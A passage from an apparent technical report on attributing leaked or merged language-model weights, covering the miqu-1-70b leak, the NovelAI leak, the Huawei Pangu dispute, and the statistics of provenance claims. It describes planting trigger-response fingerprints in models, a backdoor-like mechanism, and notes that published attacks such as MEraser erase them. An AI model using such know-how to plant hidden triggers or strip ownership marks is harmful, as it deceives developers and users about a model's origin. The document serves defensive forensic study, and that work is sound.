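A weight mark can survive rounding despite the unlearning result. Zhang and colleagues say that a change must exceed the gap between rounded values to survive, but a smaller change can survive on average over many weights, as with the 2% fine-tune in the earlier example. The model's behaviour may still revert because rounding errors elsewhere are much larger than the edit, but a developer that knows the pattern can add up the evidence across the weights.

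The projection test gives an estimate of how well this would work, with the secret pattern taking the place of the difference between two candidates. For a pattern of 0.1%, a 4-bit error of 6.3% and 7 billion weights, the standard deviation is

0.063 / (0.001 × √7,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0008

Even if the rounding errors in each block of 32 were perfectly correlated, it would be only about 0.004. This is a calculation, not a published experiment, and it assumes rounding errors are unrelated to the pattern. It suggests that a pattern 60 times smaller than the rounding error would still be easy to detect if it covered the whole model.

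A short signature is much weaker. If a developer hides 64 bits in 64 individual weights and reads each one separately, rounding to 4 bits could erase nearly all of them. Repeating each bit over many thousands of weights would help the signature survive.

If a developer distributes only quantized files, it can mark the quantized weights instead. *EmMark* (2024) is a watermark for quantized models on embedded devices. The smallest change to a 4-bit code is a whole step, or about 22% of a typical weight. Conversion to Q8_0, which has an error of about 0.5%, should preserve that change. Requantizing to a different 4-bit format would do more damage, since rounding to the new grid could undo some of the changes.

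### Trained responses at 8 and 4 bits

Trained triggers survived rounding well in *CTCC*. The table shows the share of prompts that produced the expected reply at 16 bits and then at 4 bits:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| HashChain | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 100% → 70% |
| CTCC | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99% |
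| ProFlingo (no change to the weights) | 100% → 90% | 92% → 73% | Not supported |

No method lost any replies at 8 bits. HashChain's drop on Llama 3 means that three of its ten questions stopped working.

Tsai and colleagues report that detection of RAFP fingerprints stayed high at 16 and 8 bits but fell sharply at 4. ProFlingo, the other method that only searches for prompts, also declined. Planting a response means training the model until that response is far more likely than any alternative, so small changes to the weights rarely affect it. The response to a prompt found by searching may be more likely than the alternatives by a smaller margin.

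Tsai and colleagues argue that the 4-bit model had lost much of its economic value because it also scored much worse on MMLU. This argument is weak for leaks, because 4-bit files are among the most popular ways to run a model at home. Two of the three miqu-1-70b files were at 4 bits or fewer. The experiment also used the quantization from QLoRA, a fine-tuning method, instead of GGUF, whose fitted scales may damage the model less. A developer can test its own marks by quantizing a marked copy to the common GGUF presets before release and running the triggers.

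*EverTracer* covers pruning, merging and further training, but not quantization. The unlearning study gives some indirect evidence because its original models had memorised their training texts. The score for reproducing the Harry Potter books fell from 99.8 at full precision to 85.3 at 4 bits, while the score for news articles fell from 58.4 to 34.2. A mark made of memorised text would probably remain detectable at 4 bits, though the amount lost could vary considerably with the text.

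Some marks enter a model through its training data. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) tests whether models trained on watermarked text still show the watermark after 4-bit quantization, and finds little change. Such a mark could reveal distillation but, like a match between outputs, it can't distinguish a distilled model from a stolen copy.

An analyst also has to format the trigger correctly. Tsai and colleagues tested IF on Llama 2 7B with five chat templates, and the success rate ranged from 50% to 100%. If someone has replaced the template in a GGUF header, a trigger could fail even though the mark is intact. The analyst should try the developer's original template before concluding that a mark is missing.

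### Merging dilutes the mark

A linear average multiplies a mark by the marked parent's share of the merge. Two studies measured the effect using the same merging program. *CTCC* merged a marked Llama 2 7B with WizardMath-7B, and *EverTracer* merged a marked Mistral 7B with Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The table gives the detection rate by the marked model's share. For *EverTracer*, the rate is the percentage of the 100 texts that scored above the threshold.

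| Method | Marked model | Task arithmetic, share 0.5 | Share 0.3 | Share 0.1 | TIES, share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HashChain | Llama 2 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| CTCC | Llama 2 | 98% | 7% | 0% | 96% |
| ProFlingo | Llama 2 | 88% | 64% | 52% | 64% |
| IF | Mistral | 88% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| HashChain | Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EverTracer | Mistral | 87% | 66% | 26% | 96% |
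| ProFlingo | Mistral | 54% | 54% | 65% | 54% |

CTCC fails abruptly under task arithmetic. It works almost perfectly at a share of 0.5, two thirds of the time at 0.4 and hardly ever at 0.3. Detection requires the model to give the fixed reply, so the mark can't be detected once another answer is more likely. EverTracer measures how strongly the model has memorized each text, so its results decline more gradually.

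*EverTracer* describes its method as consistently effective even at a share of 0.1, although only 26 of the 100 texts passed the test under task arithmetic. With an unmarked model, about 5 should pass, and if the texts are independent, the chance of 26 or more passing is below one in a billion. A developer could therefore recognise the merge even though most of the texts failed.

CTCC and EverTracer survive TIES much better, probably because TIES leaves some of the parents' changes out of its averages. Suppose the marked parent has a share of 0.1 and changed a weight by 0.03, while the other parent's change to that weight was small enough to discard. If the merging program divides by the shares of the parents that contributed, the result is 0.1 × 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.03, so the mark survives in full at that weight.

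The results for the older methods are less consistent. IF fails at a share of 0.5 on Llama 2 but mostly works on Mistral, and HashChain does the opposite. The text of *CTCC* says IF withstands task arithmetic better than HashChain, but its figures show the reverse. The choice of models and training settings seems to matter as much as the type of trigger.

ProFlingo's results probably reflect the model family and not the marked copy. Its detection rate on Mistral was higher when the marked model's share of the merge was 0.1 than when it was 0.3, which dilution can't explain. The other parent comes from the same base, so it may respond to many of the same prompts. Running the prompts on that parent alone would show whether it does. RAFP also identifies the family, getting the expected response to between 20% and 100% of its prompts on nine published descendants of Llama 2 7B and to none on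 five unrelated models. A developer would therefore need a planted mark to identify one customer's copy.

A weight pattern should survive merging better than a trained response. By the earlier calculation, a marked parent with a 10% share would give a projection score of about 0.1, with an uncertainty of at most about 0.005, even after 4-bit rounding. If the merge combined two customers' copies, both patterns would appear at reduced strength. Layer stacking would leave the pattern whole in every copied layer, but the developer would have to find those layers. These estimates need testing, and so does the survival of trained responses in a model that is merged and then quantized.

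### What only the developer can check

A planted mark can support a claim of ownership when no reference weights are public. As with RAFP, the developer can publish hashes before release and later reveal some of the triggers to an examiner without handing over its weights. PCS and re-derivation require the original weights, but anyone can repeat them if those weights are public.

Nobody else can test for the mark until the developer reveals the key or the triggers, but anyone who runs a copy behind an API can then block the trigger prompts. CTCC limits this problem because the model learns a general rule, so the developer can write new contradictions after disclosing some old ones.

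An examiner should also run the triggers on unrelated models and ordinary prompts on the suspect model. *CTCC* reports no false replies from its own marked models on 5,000 samples from a public instruction dataset, but a false-reply rate of 2.4% for IF and up to 10% for HashChain. Getting only one of HashChain's ten expected answers would therefore be weak evidence.

Deliberate attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers believed to be robust, so a missing mark doesn't clear a suspect. Neither *CTCC* nor *EverTracer* tests its method against MEraser, a published technique for erasing planted fingerprints. A mark may also be missing because rounding or merging removed it, or because the developer never marked that version.

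The presence of a mark doesn't prove who trained the model either. CTCC adds its mark to Llama 2, which Meta trained, and someone who obtained a leaked file could add a mark to it in the same way. A hash published before the leak rules out a mark that the leaker added later. But Tsai and colleagues warn that an outsider could also plant a trigger in the public web text a model trains on, and publish the trigger's hash first. A developer should therefore support its claim with training records or a comparison against its own weights.

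## Two leaks that spread as quantized and merged copies

Researchers mostly tested the methods described so far on published models whose parents they already knew. In a leak, outsiders don't know the parent at first. The leak of miqu-1-70b in January 2024 is a useful example because its developer explained the model's origin within days, so people could check their guesses.

### Three files and a short model card

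On or about January 28, 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the model to Hugging Face. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan that day. The upload contained three GGUF files. Dividing the file sizes listed on Hugging Face by the model's 69 billion weights gives their average precision:

| File | Size | Bits per weight |
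|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| Q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |

The Q4_K_M figure is close to the 4.84 bits that llama.cpp's documentation gives for a smaller Llama model, so that label was probably accurate.

The leaker's model card on Hugging Face, *miqu 70b*, named neither a developer nor a parent model. In it, the leaker told users to write prompts in Mistral's format and not to change the rotary position embedding settings. The card didn't include the name stored in the files' headers, but the files were still online about a year later, so an analyst could have read that name from their first few megabytes.

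One of the rotary settings, the frequency base, controls how slowly some pairs of numbers rotate. Llama 2 models normally use 10,000, but miqu-1-70b uses 1,000,000. The user who requantized the leaked files and posted the results on Hugging Face knew of only one other group of Llama 2 descendants with that value, Meta's CodeLlama programming models. The user ran the leaked Q2_K file and a Q2_K copy of CodeLlama-70b-Instruct with several values and measured perplexity, for which lower is better:

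| Frequency base | miqu-1-70b | CodeLlama-70b-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |

The leaked model worked best with this header entry set to 1,000,000, while CodeLlama worked best at 10,000, even though the user understood its published setting to be 1,000,000. An analyst can therefore check the entry by running the model, even from a heavily rounded file. The leaked model also handled passages of 6,144 tokens well, with a perplexity of 3.7 compared with 154 for CodeLlama. That fits the card's claim of a 32,000-token context, though the passages were only about a fifth of that length.

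The unusual value was good evidence that the model wasn't an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2, because a model trained at one frequency base works worse at another until it is trained further. The value didn't show who had done that training.

### What outsiders guessed

In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Arch speculations*, one participant examined the leaked model and found that it had Llama's architecture and what looked like Llama's tokenizer. The participant saw no sign of Mixtral, Mistral's mixture-of-experts model, but didn't compare any weights because that was awkward outside Hugging Face's format.

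People in another thread on Hugging Face suggested that the model was a leak of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its API, or a "frankenmerge" stitched together from other models. Someone else suggested a mixture of experts trained on text that Mistral Medium generated. The list of tensors in the header should have ruled out a mixture of experts, which needs gates and several sets of feed-forward matrices in each layer. The list couldn't rule out a merge, because averaging two models of the same shape doesn't change it.

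The clues that pointed to Mistral were weak. The prompt format came from the leaker's model card, and Llama 2's chat models mark the user's messages in almost the same way. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", but the leaker probably chose that name too. Several people thought the model's writing resembled that of Mistral's models, but so would the writing of a model distilled from Mistral's outputs.

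AI News, a newsletter that summarises Discord discussions, described a debate over whether the model was a leaked Mistral Medium or a fine-tuned Llama 2. Both theories could be right, because the first is mainly about who developed the model and the second is about which model it was derived from.

### Mistral's explanation

On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 and finished pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Mistral 7B in late September, so the retraining took at most about ten weeks.

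The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the files. Instead, Mensch suggested that the leaker "might consider attribution". VentureBeat calls his suggestion a comment, but the file history on Hugging Face shows it as a change to the model card, made from an account in his name.

Mensch's statement settled who had trained the model, which the public evidence could not do. The version was less certain, because he called it an old model and didn't say whether it was Mistral Medium. He also didn't explain how Mistral had traced the leak to the customer. The watermark may have identified the customer's copy, or the company may have relied on access records or a confession.

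Outsiders could have checked the claim about Llama 2, since Meta had published those weights, but there seems to be no published comparison. One participant in the Hugging Face thread thought that Mistral had only used the Llama architecture. If so, the PCS with Llama 2 70B should be near 0. If Mistral had continued training Meta's weights, the score should be well above 0, though it might still be far below 1, as it was for Llemma-7b (0.505). Rounding to Q5_K_M should lower the score by only about 0.1%, so any larger drop would come almost entirely from Mistral's training.

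Some observers guessed the developer correctly, but others in the same threads guessed wrong, and nobody recorded how often people on these forums misidentify anonymous models. The case is also well known partly because Mistral quickly confirmed the leak. If a developer stays silent, outsiders may never learn whether they were right.

### The dequantized copy

A user called 152334H converted the Q5_K_M file to 16 bits and published the result in safetensors format. *miqu 1 70b sf*, a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, dates this copy to January 30, the day before Mensch's statement. 152334H said the copy's shapes were "rotated less wrongly" than those in another user's earlier conversion, which may have had the rows of the attention matrices in the wrong order.

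152334H gave the copy and the original Q5_K_M file the same prompt. The two replies matched for the first 22 words, then diverged. The fluent text shows that the row order was right. Small numerical differences between two programs can change which word comes next, and every later word depends on that choice, so the divergence isn't evidence of a different model.

Labonne described the copy as "unquantized", so an analyst could mistake it for the developer's original. Its values should still lie on the Q5_K grid, although counting distinct values won't reveal the grid at 5 bits.

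The copy's licence forbids merging and specifically bans mergekit, but the copy's Hugging Face page lists 50 merges, along with 25 fine-tunes, 13 adapters (small sets of added weights) and 14 quantized versions. Uploaders declare these relationships themselves, so there may be more.

These labels usually lead back to 152334H, not Mistral. The configuration file of one 5-bit derivative on Hugging Face lists the source as "152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf". If someone used llama.cpp's current converter on a full-precision model with that entry and no model card, the GGUF header would list "152334H" as the organisation.

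The same configuration file lists the context length as 32,764, whereas later model cards list 32,768, a power of two. Two people are unlikely to make that error independently, so the number could help an analyst connect derivatives that are no longer labeled with their parent model. The error might come from the leaked file or from a later conversion, and anyone can correct it.

### Requantized files and fine-tunes

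The leaked files can serve as reference weights for all their descendants, although Mistral never published the original. The Q5_K_M file should differ from the original by only about 4%. An analyst can therefore trace a derivative to the leak without Mistral's help, but can't tell whether the leaked version was the latest or most valuable one.

The user who requantized the leaked files put many of the settings in the name of the new Q2_K file, including llama.cpp release b2035 and an imatrix computed on 400 chunks of 32 tokens. The model card identifies the sample text. Because the Q5_K_M file is also public, one could realistically try to re-derive the Q2_K, but a failed match would mean little without the user's original imatrix.

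The collection also includes files with under 2 bits per weight. One scored 78.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, while the user's Q2_K scored 86.8. By the earlier estimates for Gaussian weights, the family should still be recognisable at that size.

Senku is a fine-tune of 152334H's copy. According to its Hugging Face model card, the download has the fine-tuning already merged into the leaked weights, and the fine-tuning changes are also available separately. An analyst could subtract those changes and compare the result with 152334H's copy. The two should match closely, apart from small 16-bit rounding errors.

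Without the separate changes, the old rounding might still identify the copy that Senku came from. In a Q5_K matrix, the gap between neighbouring values is about 14% of a typical weight, seven times a 2% fine-tuning change, so the weights of a 16-bit Senku would cluster around the old values. The GGUF versions of Senku have been rounded again, which would probably hide the clusters, but their PCS with the leaked file should remain high.

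### Stacked and averaged merges

The recipe for miquliz-120b, which stacks layers of miqu and a model called lzlv, leaves out miqu's 17th, 33rd, 49th and 65th layers. An analyst who compared the models layer by layer would find these gaps, which could help confirm the recipe. The gaps wouldn't identify who made the merge, because wolfram credits the configuration to an earlier model, goliath-120b, and others could have used it.

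For another merge, miqu-1-103b, wolfram stacked layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80 of miqu to make a 120-layer model. Layers 41 to 60 of the merge therefore repeat its layers 21 to 40, and layers 81 to 100 repeat layers 61 to 80. An analyst could find these repeats without any reference weights, by comparing the file's layers with each other.

In the 16-bit version, the repeated layers should match bit for bit. In a GGUF file made without an imatrix, repeated matrices should also match exactly if they have the same number type. An imatrix would break some of these matches because it gives each layer its own importance values, and the quantizer may then use different scales. The repeats would still have a very high cosine similarity.

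wolfram's card traces the model from Mistral's unreleased original through the leaked GGUF files to the 16-bit copy. Hugging Face's automatic record stops one step after the leak, listing 152334H's copy as the base model. A survey that relied on this field would credit the model to someone who neither trained nor, as far as anyone has shown, leaked it.

Other people blended the weights instead of stacking layers. Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* (2024) describes a SLERP merge of 152334H's copy and Midnight-Rose-70B, another Llama 2 derivative. A second version followed less than two weeks later. Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* (2024) describes it as a DARE merge of the first version and Tess-70B.

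PCS might be more useful here than for most merges. If Mistral's retraining moved miqu as far from Llama 2 as Llemma moved, the cosine between miqu and Midnight-Rose would be about 0.5. An equal SLERP merge of the two would score about 0.87 against each parent, well above its score against an unrelated model but well below a true copy's. If miqu stayed close to Llama 2, all the scores would be near 1, and an analyst would need to subtract Llama 2's weights to estimate each parent's share. This is another reason to measure the distance between miqu and Llama 2.

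Tracing miqu in v1.5 takes more care because v1.0 had already diluted it. If each merge had used equal shares, miqu would make up a quarter of v1.5, unless Tess-70B also descends from miqu. An analyst should therefore include v1.0 among the candidates.

### The NovelAI image model

NovelAI, a company that sells text and image generation, disclosed in October 2022 that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its image model, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on anime-style pictures, soon circulated online. The source of the original files was known, but it was harder to tell which later models contained them. Hobbyists often merged image models, and many believed that the leaked weights had ended up in popular anime models. Much of this history comes from users' own accounts, and uploaders had reason not to list a stolen file as a parent.

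Some users looked for the leaked weights by comparing tensors for similarity. A high score is weak evidence, because Stable Diffusion's descendants resemble one another whether or not they contain anything from NovelAI. The projection test, with Stable Diffusion as the base, is more informative. A simple merge with a 30% NovelAI share should score about 0.3.

Repeated merging makes the score harder to interpret. If someone merges the leaked model equally with a clean one, then merges the result equally with two more clean models in turn, the leaked model's share falls to 12.5%. The leaked weights can also enter through several parents. An equal merge of a model with a 50% share and one with a 30% share has a 40% share, and the score doesn't show how the leaked weights entered.

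A separate team that trained Stable Diffusion on similar anime pictures might also have moved its weights partly in NovelAI's direction. Weight changes were nearly perpendicular in language models, but they may not be in image models trained on overlapping collections. Anime models published before the leak would make a good background set, since they can't contain the stolen weights. If some of them scored around 0.1, a score of 0.125 would be little reason to accuse a suspect model's maker.

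## How confident an analyst can be with a degraded copy

To turn a similarity score into a probability, an analyst has to know how often unrelated models score as high and how plausible the candidate was before the comparison. A PCS of 0.998 doesn't mean a 99.8% chance that one model came from another, and a projection score of 0.125 doesn't mean a 12.5% chance that an image model contains NovelAI's weights.

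### From a score to a probability

An analyst first picks a score threshold, such as the 0.5 that Tang and colleagues used. The hit rate is the share of related pairs that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that do. The analyst estimates the false-positive rate from the background distribution, which is the scores of models known to be unrelated. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how many times more often related pairs match than unrelated pairs.

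In Tang and colleagues' experiment, AttnDiff scored all 98 related pairs above 0.5, but also 71.4% of the unrelated pairs. An AttnDiff score above 0.5 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.714, or 1.4. REEF scored every pair above 0.5, related or not, so its ratio is 1 and a match at that threshold doesn't help show whether two models are related.

The analyst combines this ratio with the prior odds, which compare the chances for and against the candidate before the test. If 37 models are equally likely to be the source, the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 36. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

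odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

An AttnDiff match changes 1 to 36 into 1.4 to 36, which raises the candidate's probability from 2.7% to 3.7%.

### What modelDNA's counts support

In Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark, modelDNA recognised all 13 true parents and wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. A tool that makes occasional mistakes can easily make none in 107 tests, so the analyst should calculate the likelihood ratio from the worst error rates that are still reasonably consistent with the results. Dividing by the observed false-match rate of zero would make the ratio infinite.

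If the false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 107 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁷. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.8%, so 2.8% is the 95% upper bound. For a hit rate *h*, the chance of 13 hits in 13 tests is *h*¹³, which falls to 5% when *h* is 79%. The likelihood ratio that the counts support is then:

0.794 / 0.0276 ≈ 28.8

modelDNA's database holds 37 base models. If all are equally likely at first and the tool matches a suspect to one of them, the odds become 28.8 to 36, a probability of only 44%.

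This figure is based only on the match and leaves out the results for the other 36 bases. If the tool matched none of them, the evidence is stronger, because another base could be the source only if the tool both falsely matched the first base and missed the true one. The bounds above allow a miss rate of up to 21%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio against each rival rises to about 136, and the probability for the matched base rises to 79%.

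Both calculations assume that the true source is in the database. If there is an even chance that it isn't, the probability falls to 39%, because a false match would be enough to explain the result. Even 39% may be too high for a leak, because an unlisted private fine-tune of the matched base would almost certainly match too, and the analyst would then have identified the right family but the wrong version.

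### Why 107 pairs count for fewer

The 2.8% bound assumes 107 independent tests. Bin Adil and Aamir made most of the test pairs by scoring each suspect against wrong parents from other families, then added pairs that matched the parents with each other. Zephyr and OpenHermes are both fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so comparing one with Llama-2-7b is almost the same test as comparing the other with it.

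The benchmark's models come from six families, which form only 15 pairs. If each pair of families counts as one test, the upper bound on the false-positive rate rises from 2.8% to 18%. Larger experiments can have the same problem. TrFP matched none of Tang and colleagues' 672 unrelated pairs of models, which would give a bound of 0.4% if the pairs were independent. But the models come from seven families, and counting each of the 21 possible pairs of families as one test would raise the bound to 13%.

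| Assumptions | Chance that the matched base is the source |
|---|---|
| 37 equally likely bases, using the match alone | 44% |
| The tool also matched none of the other 36 | 79% |
| As in the row above, with an even chance that the source isn't listed | 39% |
| No match with the other 36, and 15 independent pairs instead of 107 | 33% |

Some of the unrelated pairs were also easy to tell apart. For example, gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b have different numbers of layers, so most of the tool's measurements can't be used on them. An analyst who has already used a file's shape to shorten the candidate list shouldn't apply an error rate that partly comes from such pairs, because the remaining candidates all have the right shape.

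None of the 107 pairs included a quantized file either. An analyst with a 2-bit copy needs a background of other 2-bit copies.

### What the gap between the scores adds

The counts don't distinguish a narrow pass from a wide one. The gap between scores for related and unrelated models was wide, most clearly for the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, which had a PCS of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model. So the real false-positive rate for scores near 1 is probably far below 2.8%.

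To state their confidence as a number, an analyst has to assume how rare extreme scores are, and Chen and colleagues' results show that such an assumption can be badly wrong. They scored 27 independently trained pairs with HuRef. The scores of 26 pairs averaged almost exactly 0, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The remaining pair, Llama-2-7b and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, scored 0.385, more than eight standard deviations above the average of the others. If scores for unrelated models followed a bell curve, a score that high would occur less than once in a million billion pairs.

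Even this outlier was well below 0.996, the score HuRef gave the least similar related pair. The gap therefore protects well against naming the wrong family, although nobody has enough data to state the exact error rate. To claim 95% confidence against 36 rivals using only the match with one base, an analyst would need a likelihood ratio of 684. Showing that by counting would take about 2,600 independent unrelated pairs, and there are far too few independently trained large models to supply them.

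### Huawei and the missing background

A full-precision file doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days, HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means reusing an ordinary model's weights to build a mixture-of-experts model and then training it further.

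The 0.927 was an average of four correlations between the models' standard-deviation curves:

| Attention matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |

Yoon and colleagues took their background range of 0.3 to 0.7 from a comparison of twelve models. But pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, although some of those models differ in size and generation. The feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also looked alike. To explain why these two models have different tokenizers, Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had reinitialized some of the vocabulary's vectors.

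Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on July 5. It denied having continued the training of another company's model and said it had made important advances in the design (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei also said it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Neither report mentions a competing measurement from Huawei. The accusers' deleted analysis is still available through the Wayback Machine.

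HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as TMTPost (2025) reported. Huawei said that some basic components drew on open-source code, which it had licensed and marked properly. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but developers do this routinely, so it is little evidence of where the weights came from.

Fifteen of Chen and colleagues' 27 unrelated pairs scored above 0.7, the top of HonestAGI's background range, and five reached 0.927. If that rate of 5 in 27 applies to Pangu, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 27 / 5, or 5.4. Someone who initially gave the accusation a 1 in 20 chance would then raise it to at most 22%. Comparing a model with more models also makes a high score by chance more likely. At the same rate, a model compared with eleven unrelated models would have about a 90% chance of reaching 0.927 with at least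 one of them, if the comparisons were independent.

The two groups may have calculated the statistic differently, so the 5.4 isn't reliable either. The hit rate is even less certain. All 20 of Chen and colleagues' pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997, so 0.927 would be low for an ordinary fine-tune. But none of those models had anything like the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported. HonestAGI's closest known example was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model. One example can't show how often upcycled models score around 0.927. The published evidence therefore doesn't establish whether Huawei copied the model.

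Weight comparisons have been more decisive in other disputes. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in September 2024 people compared the weights of Reflection-70B, a model marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and showed that the claims about it didn't hold up.

### Why unrelated normalization gains look alike

Cosine similarity exaggerates the resemblance between normalization gains because they are usually all positive and close to a common value. For example, the gains (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.987, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting the average of 1.0 leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose correlation is −1. Similarly, if two unrelated models' gains both average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their cosine will be about 0.985.

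An analyst may be tempted to make the same mistake with a GGUF file, because the gains are among the few numbers that quantization doesn't round. The analyst should subtract the average from the gains before comparing them, and score unrelated models the same way. Counting exact matches, as described earlier, is better.

### From the base model to the developer

Even a certain match with an open base model doesn't identify who trained it further. A perfect match between miqu-1-70b and Llama 2 would have identified Meta, which trained the base, but not Mistral, the developer the public wanted to identify.

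The probability that a particular organisation fine-tuned the leaked model is the probability that the analyst has identified the right base, multiplied by the probability that the organisation did the later training if so. If the analyst is 95% sure of the base and 20 organisations are equally likely to have fine-tuned it, each has a probability of 4.75%. Better evidence about the base can raise that to at most 5%. Raising it further requires evidence about the later training, such as a comparison with a candidate's private fine-tune.

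Models from the same developer might resemble each other even if they share no weights. Chen and colleagues used Trace to compare Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which differ in architecture and training text. The four pairs averaged 0.479, between the averages for independent models (0.311) and for different sizes in one series (0.650). Three of the four scored at least 0.44, compared with 4 of the 27 independent pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. But four pairs from one company are very little evidence, and Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with another company's Yi-6B (0.585) than with Qwen3-14B (0.310).

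### Significance tests

Some methods report a *p*-value instead of a similarity score. A *p*-value is the chance that an unrelated model would score at least as high as the suspect. People often misread it as the chance that the suspect is unrelated, which also depends on the prior odds that the suspect is related. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 models, of which 10 derive from a leaked one, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% hit rate. The test will flag about 9 true descendants and 50 unrelated models, so only about 15% of the flagged models will be descendants.

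The rank test by Thakur and Khoury, which compares a suspect's score with those of *n* unrelated models, can't produce a *p*-value below 1/(*n* + 1). An analyst who tests 37 candidates and wants at most a 5% chance of any false match would need a significance threshold of 0.05 / 37 for each test, which requires at least 739 unrelated models.

*SeedPrints*, a 2025 paper by Tong, Wang and colleagues, uses a different clue: the seed, a value that determines the random numbers a model contains before training. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the paper shows that biases from the seed persist through training, and it provides calibrated significance tests for detecting them. A calibrated test with a 1% threshold wrongly flags about 1% of unrelated models.

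A seed test is meant to identify the training run a model came from. All fine-tunes of a base model inherit the same starting point, so the test shouldn't be able to tell them apart or identify who made them. Its calibration also has to hold for the kind of file being examined, so an analyst with a 4-bit copy would need to confirm the false-positive rate on unrelated 4-bit copies before relying on the *p*-value.

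### Confidence by question and type of copy

The table summarizes the evidence for each question an analyst may ask. "Measured" means someone tested real models, whether or not the method worked perfectly. "Calculated" means the answer follows from arithmetic on rounding or merging. "Untested" means there seems to be no published test. The last column covers unquantized merges.

| Question | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | Dequantized | Merged |
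|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a copy of the reference weights? | Measured | Measured | Measured | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated, for copied layers |
| Which sibling version is it? | Measured | Measured | Calculated | Calculated | Calculated | Measured, for parents' shares |
| Which base model does it come from? | Measured | Measured | Measured | Calculated | Calculated | Measured |
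| Who developed it, judging by a planted mark? | Measured | Measured | Measured | Untested | Calculated | Measured |
| Who developed it, without a mark? | Measured, weak signal | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Who leaked it? | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The first-row entries for 8-bit and 4-bit files are based on exact rebuilding, which worked for all four Q8_0 files and three of four Q4_K_M files under good conditions. The base-model row is the strongest because copies and unrelated models score so far apart.

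Telling sibling versions apart is the hardest thing an analyst can do from weights. The 8-bit entry is based on Li and colleagues' test of parent-child order. At 4 bits, PCS and subspace alignment are both inadequate, and BReF has been shown to work on only six quantized models. The projection test should do better in theory, but this has not yet been shown in practice.

The same arithmetic suggests that an analyst could tell sibling models apart at 2 bits. With a rounding error of 33%, a 2% difference between siblings and half a million sampled weights, the projection score has a standard deviation of about 0.023. If the errors in each block of 16 weights were perfectly correlated, it would be about 0.09, and the two versions would still be more than ten standard deviations apart. But heavy rounding distorts the score systematically, so the analyst would have to quantize both versions to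 the same format and score those copies too. Exact rebuilding could also distinguish the versions, since a 2% fine-tune should change about 1.4% of the 2-bit codes.

The dequantized column follows from the results at the quantized file's precision, so the analyst should establish that precision first. An analyst who treats a dequantized 4-bit file as a full-precision original will expect a PCS of almost exactly 1 and may mistake the rounding error for fine-tuning.

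When a model is merged and then quantized, most entries in the last column are no longer "measured." The parents' shares are only calculated, and whether trained responses survive is untested. The last row has no evidence because even a mark unique to one customer identifies only the copy, not the person who leaked it.

### When to withhold a verdict

If a false accusation is *c* times as harmful as missing a real copy, an analyst should accuse someone only if the probability that the model is a copy is above *c* / (*c* + 1). That threshold is 95% for *c* = 20 and 99% for *c* = 100. The 44% and 79% calculated from modelDNA's counts are below both.

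Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool around this imbalance because they consider a false accusation its worst failure. It names no parent when the evidence is inconclusive, and it describes matching weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from" a model. It flags a contradiction only when an uploader has claimed a different parent, so leaving the parent field empty never counts against anyone.

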